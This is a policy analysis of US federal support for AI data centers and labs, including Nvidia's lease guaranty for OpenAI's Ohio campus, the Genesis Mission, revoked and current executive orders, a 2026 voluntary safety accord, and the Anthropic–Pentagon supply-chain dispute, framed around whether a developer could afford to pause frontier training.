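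Starting in 2028, the guaranty takes effect for each building once SB Energy has it ready for use. It lasts up to 20 years from the start of each lease. It ends earlier if OpenAI receives a satisfactory credit rating or terminates the lease "in accordance with its terms." Nvidia also mentions "other customary termination events" but doesn't list them.

Federal regulators have made this kind of deal somewhat easier. In July, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that certain data center debt was exempt from a rule that makes sponsors keep part of the risk. Fortune reported that this would help Nvidia bring in outside money. The exemption depends on the type of debt, not the quality of a tenant's models.

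### What a training halt would change

Under the terms Nvidia has described, missed rent would trigger the guaranty, whatever the reason, but a decision to stop training would not by itself. OpenAI says it wants the campus for "frontier training and growing demand for our products," and it could keep using the buildings for inference.

SB Energy expects about $430 billion from its data center contracts. If Ohio's share is proportional to its capacity, OpenAI will owe roughly $20 billion a year in rent there once all 8 gigawatts are ready, before paying for chips. OpenAI expects about $36 billion in total revenue this year. A developer whose revenue stopped growing because it had stopped improving its models could struggle to pay that rent.

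OpenAI pays only for finished capacity, so if it stopped training in 2027, it would not yet owe any rent on the Ohio site. The first 800 megawatts would cost perhaps $2 billion a year from 2028, and the rent would rise as SB Energy completed more buildings. OpenAI could therefore afford a short pause early in the project far more easily than a long one in the 2030s.

If OpenAI missed payments, Nvidia would largely decide who used the site next. It could give OpenAI up to a year to recover, which might be enough for a developer that planned a temporary pause. But Nvidia makes its money on the site by selling new chips, and a company still training frontier models would probably buy more of them than one that had stopped. Nvidia has already named AI labs among the possible replacement tenants, and it would have reason to prefer one even without government direction.

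OpenAI might also be able to leave some of the buildings without defaulting. The guaranty refers to OpenAI terminating a lease, which implies that the leases allow this in some circumstances. These could be narrow, such as SB Energy failing to deliver a building on time, or include a right to leave for a fee. There are 17 leases, so if OpenAI needed only a third of the capacity for inference, it might keep six buildings and give up 11, unless defaulting on or ending one lease affects the others.

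The second half of the campus is more exposed to a halt in training. SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank's SB Energy AI infrastructure unit files to go public* (2026) reports that Nvidia has an option to extend its guaranty to the remaining 3.75 gigawatts or so, and that OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia doesn't. Nvidia says it supports sites where it sees lasting demand for several generations of its chips. If OpenAI stopped training before Nvidia decided, that demand would look weaker, and other guarantors might be wary too. OpenAI could then lose some of its future capacity even if it paid all its bills on time.

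The public documents leave a few important gaps. Nvidia published the guaranty as an exhibit to its quarterly report, with the tenant's name redacted. The guaranty is tied to a lease, a power purchase agreement and a transmission agreement, any of which might restrict how OpenAI uses the site or let someone else end the arrangement. A clause requiring OpenAI to keep training would be surprising, because SB Energy and its lenders need rent and can collect it just as well from a tenant that only runs finished models. The terms of the federal land lease are harder to predict, because the government may want more from the site than rent.

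## What do AI developers gain from the Genesis Mission and the national laboratories?

AI developers deal directly with the government in the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to speed up science with AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed agreements with the department, whereas most federal help with land and power goes to site developers and utilities. So far, the AI developers appear to be giving more than they receive. They have promised national laboratories free models and computing, and in return they get feedback from scientists, help with safety testing and a better chance of winning contracts later.

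### The laboratories and the executive order

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, several of which grew out of the Manhattan Project. Their scientists work on subjects ranging from particle physics to batteries, and some of the laboratories run supercomputers that are among the world's fastest. Three laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain nuclear weapons.

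Trump launched the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Energy Secretary to build a platform combining the national laboratories' supercomputers, AI models and the government's scientific data, which he called the world's largest collection of such data. Scientists would use the platform to train models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Energy Department has since set a goal of doubling the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade.

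Section 5 of the order covers outside partners. They can be organizations with "advanced AI, data, or computing capabilities or scientific domain expertise." A frontier developer fits that description, but so does a chipmaker or a university with good data. Trump also told the Secretary to:

- write standard agreements for sharing data and models;
- set policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions, including those from experiments directed by AI;
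- impose strict data-access and cybersecurity rules on outside partners;
- vet anyone who wants to use the platform.

The Genesis Mission order leaves the most valuable question, who owns the results, to later policies. Trump did not promise AI developers any data or permission to train commercial models on it, and he did not require partners to keep training. Like his permitting order, the Genesis Mission order depends on appropriations and creates no enforceable rights, so a company that the Department of Energy dropped could not use it to get back in.

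### From memorandums to research awards

The Department of Energy started with memorandums of understanding, statements of intent that usually commit neither side to spend money. It had signed them with 24 organizations by December 18, 2025, according to its *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025). Besides the four frontier developers, the signatories included Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, the consulting firm Accenture and XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs innovation prizes. Each had either answered a request for information or already had a related project with the department and its laboratories.

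In February 2026 the Department of Energy set up the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes as a single point of access to the consortium's members and their resources. Members join working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics. RTI International, the nonprofit that runs the consortium for the department, expects members to build things together "under future project agreements," so membership is not itself a contract.

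The first large competition for research money opened in March, with $293 million available. Small teams could get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months, and large teams could get more over three years, according to Stanford University's guide for applicants (2026). The official listing, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), did not restrict who could apply. Each large team needed one partner from the national laboratories or their research facilities and one from industry.

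Mississippi State University's *Genesis Mission* explains that any for-profit entity would satisfy that second requirement, so a mining company would qualify as well as an AI developer such as OpenAI. Companies also had to contribute at least 20% of the cost of research and development, and half the cost of some projects, according to Inside Government Contracts' *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (2026).

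*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that the department received more than 5,000 applications. The department chose 278 of them in July. Universities led 168 of the winning teams, laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Companies were more common as team members, making up 157 of the 342 participating institutions. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to a project led by Idaho National Laboratory that will use AI to speed up nuclear energy, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026).

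In October the Department of Energy added 12 large awards worth $159 million in total, about $13 million each. The award leaders include MIT, Harvard and Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company developing fusion power. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI) reports 297 projects in the first year.

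### Who is paying whom

The funding for the research competition is one of several sums that officials have announced. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) describes the first, which came two weeks after the order.

| Announced | Contributor | Amount | Purpose or form |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Energy Department | Over $320 million | AI capabilities, including the platform |
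| March 2026 | Energy Department | $293 million | Research teams |
| July 2026 | About 15 federal agencies | Over $5 billion | The mission as a whole |
| July 2026 | Consortium members | Over $800 million | Computing, models, expertise and some direct funding |
| October 2026 | 11 companies | $2.4 billion | AI tools and computing credits |

These figures seem to overlap. Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, put industry's total at $2.5 billion in late November. That is less than the July and October pledges combined, so the October figure probably includes some of July's pledges. The agencies' $5 billion may also include the Energy Department's own awards.

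Nvidia pledged $1 billion of the October total, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). The other eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. Chipmakers therefore pledged more than 60% of the support, and they have a commercial reason to do so because laboratories buy a lot of chips.

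OpenAI's pledge equals about 0.6% of the revenue it expects this year. The pledge may cost OpenAI less than its stated value, because companies often value credits at the price a customer would pay. If running the models costs OpenAI half that price, the pledge costs it about $100 million. The cost would be higher than that if OpenAI were so short of chips that free use by scientists displaced paying customers.

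OpenAI can't be doing this mainly for the research money. Its pledge is more than two-thirds of what the department offered all the teams in the March competition combined, and the company would have had to share the costs of any project it joined. The department's summary figures do not show how much of the award money goes to AI developers.

### What the developers get back

One benefit is feedback from people who are hard to hire. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes an event at which more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own fields and gave structured feedback to guide the development of future systems. If each scientist spent eight hours and their time was worth $150 an hour, the event provided about $1.2 million of labor. That figure understates the feedback's value if a physicist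 notices mistakes that nobody else would, but it is small next to a $200 million pledge.

A developer that stopped training would benefit less from this feedback because it would not be building a more capable model. It could still use some of the feedback to improve the products around its existing models. Anthropic expects to apply lessons from its work with the department to the AI tools that researchers use.

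Help with safety is harder to replace. Anthropic worked with the NNSA on a nuclear risk classifier, a program that checks for signs that someone is using a model for dangerous nuclear work. A private company would struggle to do this well alone because much of the necessary information is classified. OpenAI and Los Alamos have developed tests of how scientists can safely use AI in biology laboratories. A developer that stopped training would still need safeguards for the models it was selling, and tests like these could help it decide when to resume.

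The laboratories' data might be worth more to developers than the other benefits, but there is little evidence that developers are getting it. Anthropic says Claude could draw on 50 years of Energy Department research, but Claude can do that by reading documents while it helps a laboratory scientist, without Anthropic receiving a copy for training. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentioned permission to train commercial models on laboratory data when it announced its partnership, and the order's rules on classified, private and proprietary material would make broad permission difficult to grant.

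The partnerships also bring companies into contact with officials. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic went to the White House for the December 2025 launch, where industry participants met Energy Secretary Wright. His department also controls land and loans, so a good relationship with it could help a developer get those too. But it doesn't protect a company from conflict with other parts of the government. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court when it joined the October pledge.

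Paid work may be the largest benefit in the long run. Lawrence Livermore has already rolled out Claude, and OpenAI's memorandum allows for further agreements. Scientists who build their methods around one company's model during a free trial may want to keep using it when the credits run out.

The Department of Energy has made supplier lock-in harder by requiring products made for the mission to be "architecture-agnostic," which should keep them from depending on one company's technology. The department says winners of research awards can apply to use a Model Access Gateway and will have models from its industry partners. In August it also began taking applications for a Genesis Open Models Initiative, which is listed in the department's *The Genesis Mission* (2025).

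### Who uses the laboratories' supercomputers?

The laboratories traditionally buy or lease their supercomputers with public money and let outside researchers compete for time on them. Researchers who publish their results generally pay nothing, while companies that want to keep theirs private pay the full cost. Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, works this way.

Some newer machines are partnerships with the companies that make or run the hardware. The Department of Energy (2026) lists Lux as a partnership with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice as partnerships with Oracle and Nvidia. When the department announced the AMD deal in October 2025, an official told Reuters that the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would host them, and both sides would share the computing power.

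It isn't clear who will own each machine or what the companies may do with their share. Oracle rents computing to OpenAI elsewhere, so it could in principle sell its share of a laboratory machine to an AI developer. There is no public evidence that it has done so, or that any developer trains commercial models on a laboratory supercomputer. OpenAI has put already trained models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three weapons laboratories to use.

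The laboratories' machines would also be small for training a frontier model. Nvidia has said that Solstice, the largest of the three partnership machines, will have 100,000 of its chips, while developers now use hundreds of thousands at once. Gaining or losing access to machines like these would therefore have little effect on the training capacity of a developer or its rivals.

### Does Genesis take money from other research?

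Some critics say the Energy Department is funding Genesis with money from its other science programs. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, rejected reports of this in a November 2026 interview with Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). He has also told Wilkinson that a lack of funding limits the mission and that it needs more support from Congress.

An agency that commits money to a new program without a new appropriation must either take it from something else or relabel work it already planned. On the day the White House announced the agencies' $5 billion, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, released a report urging the government to shift research funding from universities toward individual scientists and systems ready for AI. However, universities led 60% of the projects that the Energy Department chose that day.

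Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office in fiscal 2027, and a Senate committee has proposed at most about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. Lawmakers had not passed a final budget by late November, and the department's temporary funding runs out on December 11. Settling the critics' complaint would require comparing each laboratory's spending before and after Genesis began. Even if the critics are right, the published awards suggest that most of the money has moved from some scientists to others rather than to AI developers.

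### Could a developer remain a partner after it stopped training?

A developer that stopped training could probably remain a Genesis partner for some time by supplying its existing models. The closest the order comes to requiring frontier status is listing "advanced AI" as one of several ways to qualify, and an advanced model would not lose that status as soon as its developer paused. The laboratories mainly need inference, and a paused developer might be able to offer them more of it by using the chips it had used for training.

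The larger risk is that the department has no obligation to keep using a particular company's models. A memorandum can lapse without leading to a contract, and the department can withdraw from an award while it is still negotiating the terms. A halt in training might also annoy officials, since Trump justified the mission as part of a race for dominance in AI. But if they cut off a company whose models scientists were using, they would disrupt the department's research and might lose hundreds of millions of dollars in free computing.

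The consortium grew from about 40 outside organizations in July to around 70 in November, and it includes rival developers. Membership is not limited, so if one developer left, the others would not gain a place they had lacked. Award money and scientists' time are limited, so a rival might pick up some projects and future contracts, but it would have to supply the models and computing itself.

A long halt would be harder to sustain. If competitors' models became much better, scientists could switch to them through the same platform, even if no official decided to punish the developer for pausing. The developer could slow this by offering more engineers, cheaper computing or models specialized for particular laboratories, but it would have trouble keeping users whose problems only the newer models could solve.

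## Does any of this support depend on leading the frontier?

No federal program now in force requires a company to have one of the best AI models, or to be training one. President Biden designed a program around frontier training in January 2025, but Trump revoked it six months later, before any company had won a site under it. It is harder to tell whether officials informally favor frontier developers, because the companies with the best models are also among the few that can use a gigawatt of power.

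### What the rules say

The last column of the table assumes that the developer keeps serving its existing models and paying its bills.

| Program | Who is eligible | Who has benefited | Rationed? | Effect of a training halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential endorsement | Anyone the president chooses | Stargate's partners | No | Could end at once |
| Energy Department land | Companies that can finance and run a site | SB Energy, Brookfield, Amentum | Yes, by ready sites and officials' time | None directly |
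| Permitting relief | Projects with over 100 megawatts of new AI load, and their suppliers | Site developers and power companies | Only by officials' time | None |
| New grid connection rules | Any large electricity user | Nobody yet | Yes, where power is short | None if the developer keeps its connection |
| Energy loans | Mostly utilities and power plant owners | Southern Company, AEP Texas and others | Barely, with $289 billion left | None |
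| Federal tax deduction | Any company that buys equipment | Chip owners such as Oracle | No | Smaller deductions if it buys fewer chips |
| State sales tax exemptions | Projects above a set size | Data center owners and operators | No | None |
| Commerce Department financing | Same projects as permitting relief | Nobody known | Yes, if Congress funds it | Terms not set |
| Genesis Mission | Organizations with useful AI, data, computing or scientific skills | Mostly universities and laboratories, with AI developers as partners | Awards are, membership isn't | Could stay on with existing models |
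| Biden's frontier sites (revoked) | Companies planning frontier training | Nobody | Yes, by the number of sites | No duty to keep training |

Only the president's endorsement could disappear because of a halt alone, and a rival would gain no land, power or money from its loss.

### Biden's order on frontier data centers

Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on January 14, 2025. It defined a "frontier AI data center" as one that could develop a model roughly matching or surpassing the state of the art "within a reasonable time frame." Officials could compare models by their performance or by the computing used to make them.

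This standard rises every year. Suppose a data center could train a state-of-the-art model in three months. If the computing used for such models then grew 4.5-fold in a year, the same chips would need more than 13 months to train a state-of-the-art model the next year. Biden didn't say how long a "reasonable" time was, so officials would have had to decide when an aging data center no longer met the standard.

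He told the Defense and Energy Departments to identify at least three sites each, if possible, by the end of February 2025 and to announce winning companies by June 30. Construction was meant to start by January 2026, and the campuses were meant to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Paducah, the largest project in the current land program, is due to be finished about four years after that.

Applicants would normally have had to describe the frontier training they planned to do at the site. The 16 selection criteria included the quality of those plans and the skill of the applicant's AI scientists and engineers. But the Energy Department later said it would accept a data center at Oak Ridge that only ran finished models.

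Even under Biden's order, a developer with no models of its own could have won a site. A partner could have done the training, and the building's owner did not have to operate it. Biden also tried to keep the largest companies from taking every site. Officials were to consider whether an applicant already had a federal site, consult the attorney general about competition, and choose at least one proposal from a group of small or medium-sized organizations if a qualified one applied. In the White House's *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order* (2025), he promised some of the new capacity to small businesses and startups.

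The leases would have come with conditions, as far as the departments' legal powers and the national interest allowed:

- **Power.** The companies had to obtain enough new clean generation to match the data center's electricity use hour by hour.
- **Security.** They had to follow standards for cyber, supply-chain and physical security. These covered model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs and that a thief would need in order to copy it.
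- **Testing.** They had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department, to help it evaluate models at the site for national security and other serious risks.
- **Investors.** They had to report who was financing the project and limit the role of anyone the government considered a security concern.
- **Government use.** They had to give the government access to models for national security work on terms at least as good as the market's.
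- **Cost.** They had to pay fair market rent and cover the cost of environmental reviews, new power lines and eventual demolition.

None of the ten lease terms required a tenant to keep training. A data center also counted as frontier because of what it could do, so stopping training would not have changed its status until the state of the art advanced.

A halt could have redirected some computing, though mostly to firms other than the developer's main rivals. The companies had to plan how to offer startups and small firms computing "not dedicated to supporting frontier AI training", unless another provision had already allocated it. A developer that stopped training would have had much more such computing.

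Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025, in his own order on data center permitting, and gave no reason there. He replaced Biden's frontier definition with criteria based on a project's size. Data Center Frontier's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argued that this opened federal help to companies well beyond giants like Google and Meta, including operators that rent space in one building to many customers.

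The new order does not require clean power, model testing or protection for model weights. It directs the Interior and Energy Departments to consult Commerce about which companies should get federal sites. Officials have some discretion in that choice, but the order does not instruct them to favor companies with the best models. Under Biden, applicants had to show plans for frontier training, so a developer considering a halt has less to fear from the written rules now than it would have had then.

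### The race with China

Presidents of both parties have justified this help as a way to keep the United States ahead. Biden wrote in his order that competitors were already racing to take the lead. Trump revoked that order on the day he released his main AI policy document, which is called *Winning the AI Race*. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) lists domestic infrastructure as one of the document's three pillars. CIO Dive quoted Trump as saying the United States would do "whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence."

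Taken literally, this argument supports helping a country rather than a particular company. A gigawatt in Ohio serves that purpose whichever American developer trains there. Sacks made much the same point when he said that other frontier companies would replace one that failed. An official who thinks this way would worry about a halt if the developer were far ahead of every other American company, or if several companies stopped together. Otherwise, the official would mainly want someone to keep using the power, which makes redirection more likely.

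Trump may not reason so dispassionately. In May 2026 he declined to sign an order on government reviews of frontier models, saying he didn't want to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). In September he said that the race with China would have a winner and a loser and no "second place" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He might well resent a company that limited itself, since he rejects government limits for fear of losing the lead.

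### Do officials favor frontier developers anyway?

Trump made the remark about second place on September 29, 2026, the day he hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House. Amodei, one of the most vocal advocates of slowing AI development, attended and told reporters there that the technology had "very real risks." The same day, Altman said on CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model." OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before, but its president, Greg Brockman, joined Trump for the meeting.

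So neither company lost its invitation by talking about restraint. This is weak evidence about what would happen in a real halt, since both were still training new models. Amodei also presented caution as part of the race. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quoted him as saying that everyone needed to work together to "win safely."

An invitation is also weak evidence that officials are rewarding good models. Nvidia's chief executive sat beside Trump, and *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon also attended. All three companies are better known for chips or cloud computing than for frontier models. Political donations may have helped some companies. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety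 pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

The stronger evidence for favoritism is that frontier developers end up with the largest sites. OpenAI will have about 8 gigawatts in Ohio, partly on federal land, and Anthropic uses the largest AI data center in operation. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if officials were choosing projects based on their tenants' models.

The cost of such sites explains the same pattern. OpenAI's rent in Ohio is roughly $2.5 billion a year per gigawatt, excluding chips. Only a frontier developer or a very large cloud company is likely to have enough customers to justify that rent, so a site developer looking for a tenant would talk to the same few companies even if no official cared about the frontier.

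The evidence favors the cost explanation in cases where the two explanations would lead to different choices. The Energy Department chose Brookfield for Paducah and backed the Ohio campus before it had an announced frontier tenant. OpenAI needed Nvidia's credit at the Ohio campus even though it has some of the best models in the world. It would be evidence for the other explanation if officials had chosen a bidder with better models over a better-financed one, but no such case is publicly known.

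The two explanations overlap. Lenders trust OpenAI partly because they expect its future models to bring in customers. A developer that fell far behind could therefore lose access to large sites even if no official decided against it.

### The September 2026 accord and its deadlines

The government could base its support on safety instead of frontier status. A developer that stopped training because it could not make its next model safe would keep its support, while a rival that continued without adequate safeguards might lose some. The government already has a written safety agreement with the main developers, but it has not connected that agreement to its help with land, permits or power.

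Trump signed the agreement on September 29 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. It is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, and according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) it runs to fewer than 400 words. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company promises to:

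1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems;
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee the work and see that problems get fixed.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies set no dates at first but did so in December, after meeting the White House's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims for its board committee to have met. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

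A company that misses these deadlines faces no stated penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding," but Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. On the day he signed it, Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly. He said the executives had agreed to win over local communities, for example by giving more money to schools or reducing energy costs. He did not make federal help conditional on either those promises or the accord.

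Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch but did not sign, and neither is publicly known to have lost federal help since. This is limited evidence, because only two months have passed and officials may not have expected companies known mainly for cloud computing to join.

Stopping training would not break the accord. Its promises apply to models in use as well as models in training, so a developer that stopped training would still need audits for the products it was selling. Stopping might also be the simplest way to fix a problem that an auditor found in a model still being trained.

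### Proposals to attach safety conditions

Biden's lease terms are the most detailed official attempt to trade infrastructure help for security. The Institute for Progress has proposed a similar trade, in which the government would speed up permits and power for very large AI campuses if companies protected their models better against theft. Under either version, a developer could stop training and keep its site as long as it secured its existing models.

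OpenAI has suggested using government contracts instead. Its *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic governments, not any single company, should decide how fast AI advances. Its proposals include a "procurement gate," which would apparently make safety requirements a condition of selling AI to the government. The gate would apply directly to AI developers, wherever their data centers were, but would not affect a site developer's permit or power supply.

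The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the duties listed in the blueprint have to be carried out in sequence, and that OpenAI leaves out some of the steps. The procurement gate is one of the requirements that depend on the missing steps, and infrastructure conditions would depend on them too. For example, the Energy Department could not fairly refuse a lease because of a bad safety audit until officials had decided what an audit should measure and who was qualified to do it.

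Officials could also use safety conditions to punish companies they disliked for other reasons. The Center for American Progress argues that a program is voluntary "in name only" when the administration penalizes companies that refuse its requests, and cites the administration's use of export controls on Anthropic. A precise standard applied by an independent body would be harder to abuse than a general duty to be safe. But precise standards can go out of date quickly in AI, so someone would need the power to revise them.

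Even well-designed conditions would apply only to government help. A developer on private land with its own gas plant might need little of that help, and could avoid the conditions by forgoing it. Conditions on grid power would give the government more influence, because grid power is harder to do without. But federal law prohibits undue discrimination between electricity customers, so Congress would probably have to authorize any rule that gave safer AI developers faster connections.

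Congress may soon be more interested in imposing conditions. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in November on a campaign that backed curbs on data center construction, according to *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026). Two days after the vote, OpenAI asked lawmakers to make data center developers pay their own electricity costs and to limit developers' use of nondisclosure agreements with local officials. It also asked for incentives for AI companies to use less power when the grid is under strain. These requests respond to complaints from people who live near data centers, and the conditions would apply to a campus whether or not it trained dangerous models.

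### How other governments set their terms

The European Union comes closest to Biden's approach. Under a plan the European Commission announced in February 2025, public money would help build up to five "AI gigafactories," each with about 100,000 advanced chips, for training very large models. The EU would pay up to 17% of the capital cost, participating countries would at least match that, and private investors would provide most of the rest. In return, the public funders would receive a share of the computing time. The builders need a facility that can train such models, not a leading model of their own.

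The British government asked applicants for AI Growth Zone status to show that a site could get at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030. It offers the zones faster planning decisions and help with grid connections. The status belongs to the place, so a zone keeps it if a tenant leaves. OpenAI's paused British project was to include a site in the zone in north-east England, which can still host other companies.

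In China, many city governments give companies, often smaller ones, vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting computing. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips, but not for those that used Nvidia's. An AI developer there could stop training and keep the discount by running its finished models on Chinese chips, while a competitor with better models would pay full price if it used Nvidia's.

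## Can the government take support away from an AI developer?

Federal officials can drop an AI developer as a partner or customer within hours. Ending a signed lease or revoking a permit would take much longer and require a stronger legal reason. Only a legislature can repeal a tax deduction. The closest thing to a real test is Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, in which Anthropic lost government customers but kept its data centers.

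### What officials can withdraw most easily

The table runs from the easiest kind of support to withdraw to the hardest.

| Support | How officials could withdraw it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Political goodwill | Stop praising or inviting the company | None in law |
| Nonbinding memorandum | Give notice or let it lapse | Losing what the company was providing |
| Unsigned lease | Stop negotiating | Delay to the government's own project |
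| Procurement contract | End it for convenience, or exclude the supplier on security grounds | Paying for work done and replacing the product |
| Signed lease | Use a termination clause or prove a breach | Claims for damages |
| Issued permit | Revoke it under the law that governs it | Finding a valid ground and following the required procedure |
| General tax rule | Pass a new law | Opposition from everyone else who benefits |

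The government can usually end a federal contract for its own convenience. It then pays for the work done so far, but not for the profit the company expected on the rest. To end a signed lease, officials generally need grounds in the lease itself, such as unpaid rent or the foreign-influence clause planned for Oak Ridge. Leases on military bases are easier to end unless officials have given up their right to revoke them.

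A permit holder has more protection. For example, the Army Corps can revoke a wetlands permit if the builder breaks the permit's conditions, but a tenant's decision to stop training an AI model is unrelated to those conditions. Tax rules are the hardest to use against one company. The Constitution forbids laws that punish a named party without a trial, and a federal statute bars the president from asking for an audit of a particular taxpayer.

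Site developers and power companies hold most of the leases and permits, so an AI developer's own dealings with the government are mainly the kinds that are easiest to withdraw. An official angry with a developer could therefore act against it quickly, but this would free up little land or power for its rivals.

### What the government withdrew from Anthropic

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

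Judge Rita Lin recounted the government's dispute with Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for agencies that needed a transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

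The Pentagon made the designation formal on March 3 under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the two resulting designations in different courts, which is why only one is still in effect.

| Measure | Legal authority | Who had to stop using or dealing with Anthropic | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's directive | He cited none | All federal agencies | Ruled unlawful retaliation (August 2026) |
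| Hegseth's ban on business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | All military contractors, suppliers and partners | Ruled unlawful (August 2026) |
| First designation | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Suppliers of sensitive military systems | Ruled unlawful (August 2026) |
| Second designation | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The Pentagon, and contractors on its work | Upheld (September 2026), rehearing requested |

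Civilian agencies quickly restricted Claude. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on February 27, and the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, removed it from a shared AI service. The State Department, the Treasury and Homeland Security soon dropped it too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use it.

The Energy Department's involvement matters most here because the department also runs the federal land program and the Genesis Mission. Its nuclear security agency, NNSA, told its teams to pause NNSA-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. NNSA had helped Anthropic build its nuclear risk classifier, and it oversees Lawrence Livermore, which had rolled out Claude. Lin did not say which projects stopped, but the orders show that a developer in a dispute with one department can quickly lose work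 with another.

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court. Agencies could then choose to use Claude again, but she did not require the Pentagon to keep using it.

### Why two courts reached different results

Judge Lin ruled on August 27 that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's measures. The government then had to prove that it would have taken them anyway.

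Lin relied heavily on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who was negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote that the company had become a greater risk partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press." But on March 4, the day after the formal designation, he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin doubted that Michael would have written this if he really feared the company might sabotage military systems.

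She also found that the designation did not meet the law's requirements. Under 10 U.S.C. 3252, a supply-chain risk is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Anthropic had argued openly about a contract. It could not change or shut off a Claude model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the Pentagon tested each new model before using it. Hegseth had not given Congress the required explanation of why milder measures would not work.

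A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25. The law behind it, 41 U.S.C. 4713, covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person," so the government did not have to treat Anthropic as an adversary. The judges found, by two votes to one, "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that using Claude posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

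The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that the exclusion harmed the company, but they found no link between the two. In a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had called for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon gave it work and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon acted only after Anthropic refused a contract term. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion, so she did not decide the speech question.

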